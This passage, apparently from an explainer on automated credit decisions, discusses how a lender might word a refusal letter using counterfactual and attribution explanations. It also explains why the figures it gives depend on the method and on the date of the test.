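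The first paragraph meets most of the requirements of American law. The last follows the Court of Justice's suggestion and is probably the most valuable to the applicant, because she learns from it that clearing her debt would have been enough for approval. She could not have worked this out from the middle paragraph, where debt has the smaller number. If the letter had to be shorter, the lender could move the middle paragraph to a second page for an adviser or regulator. The lender should not print the 40 and the 20 without the baseline and the method, because resetting one input at a time would have given 60 and 40 for the same refusal.

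The lender should also date the test result, because it describes the model used to refuse her, and the lender may have retrained that model or moved the cut-off by the time she has paid off her debt. She may also have spent savings or worked longer hours to pay it off, which would change other entries in her record. The lender can truthfully tell her what would have happened on the day it refused her, but it shouldn't present this as a promise about her next application.
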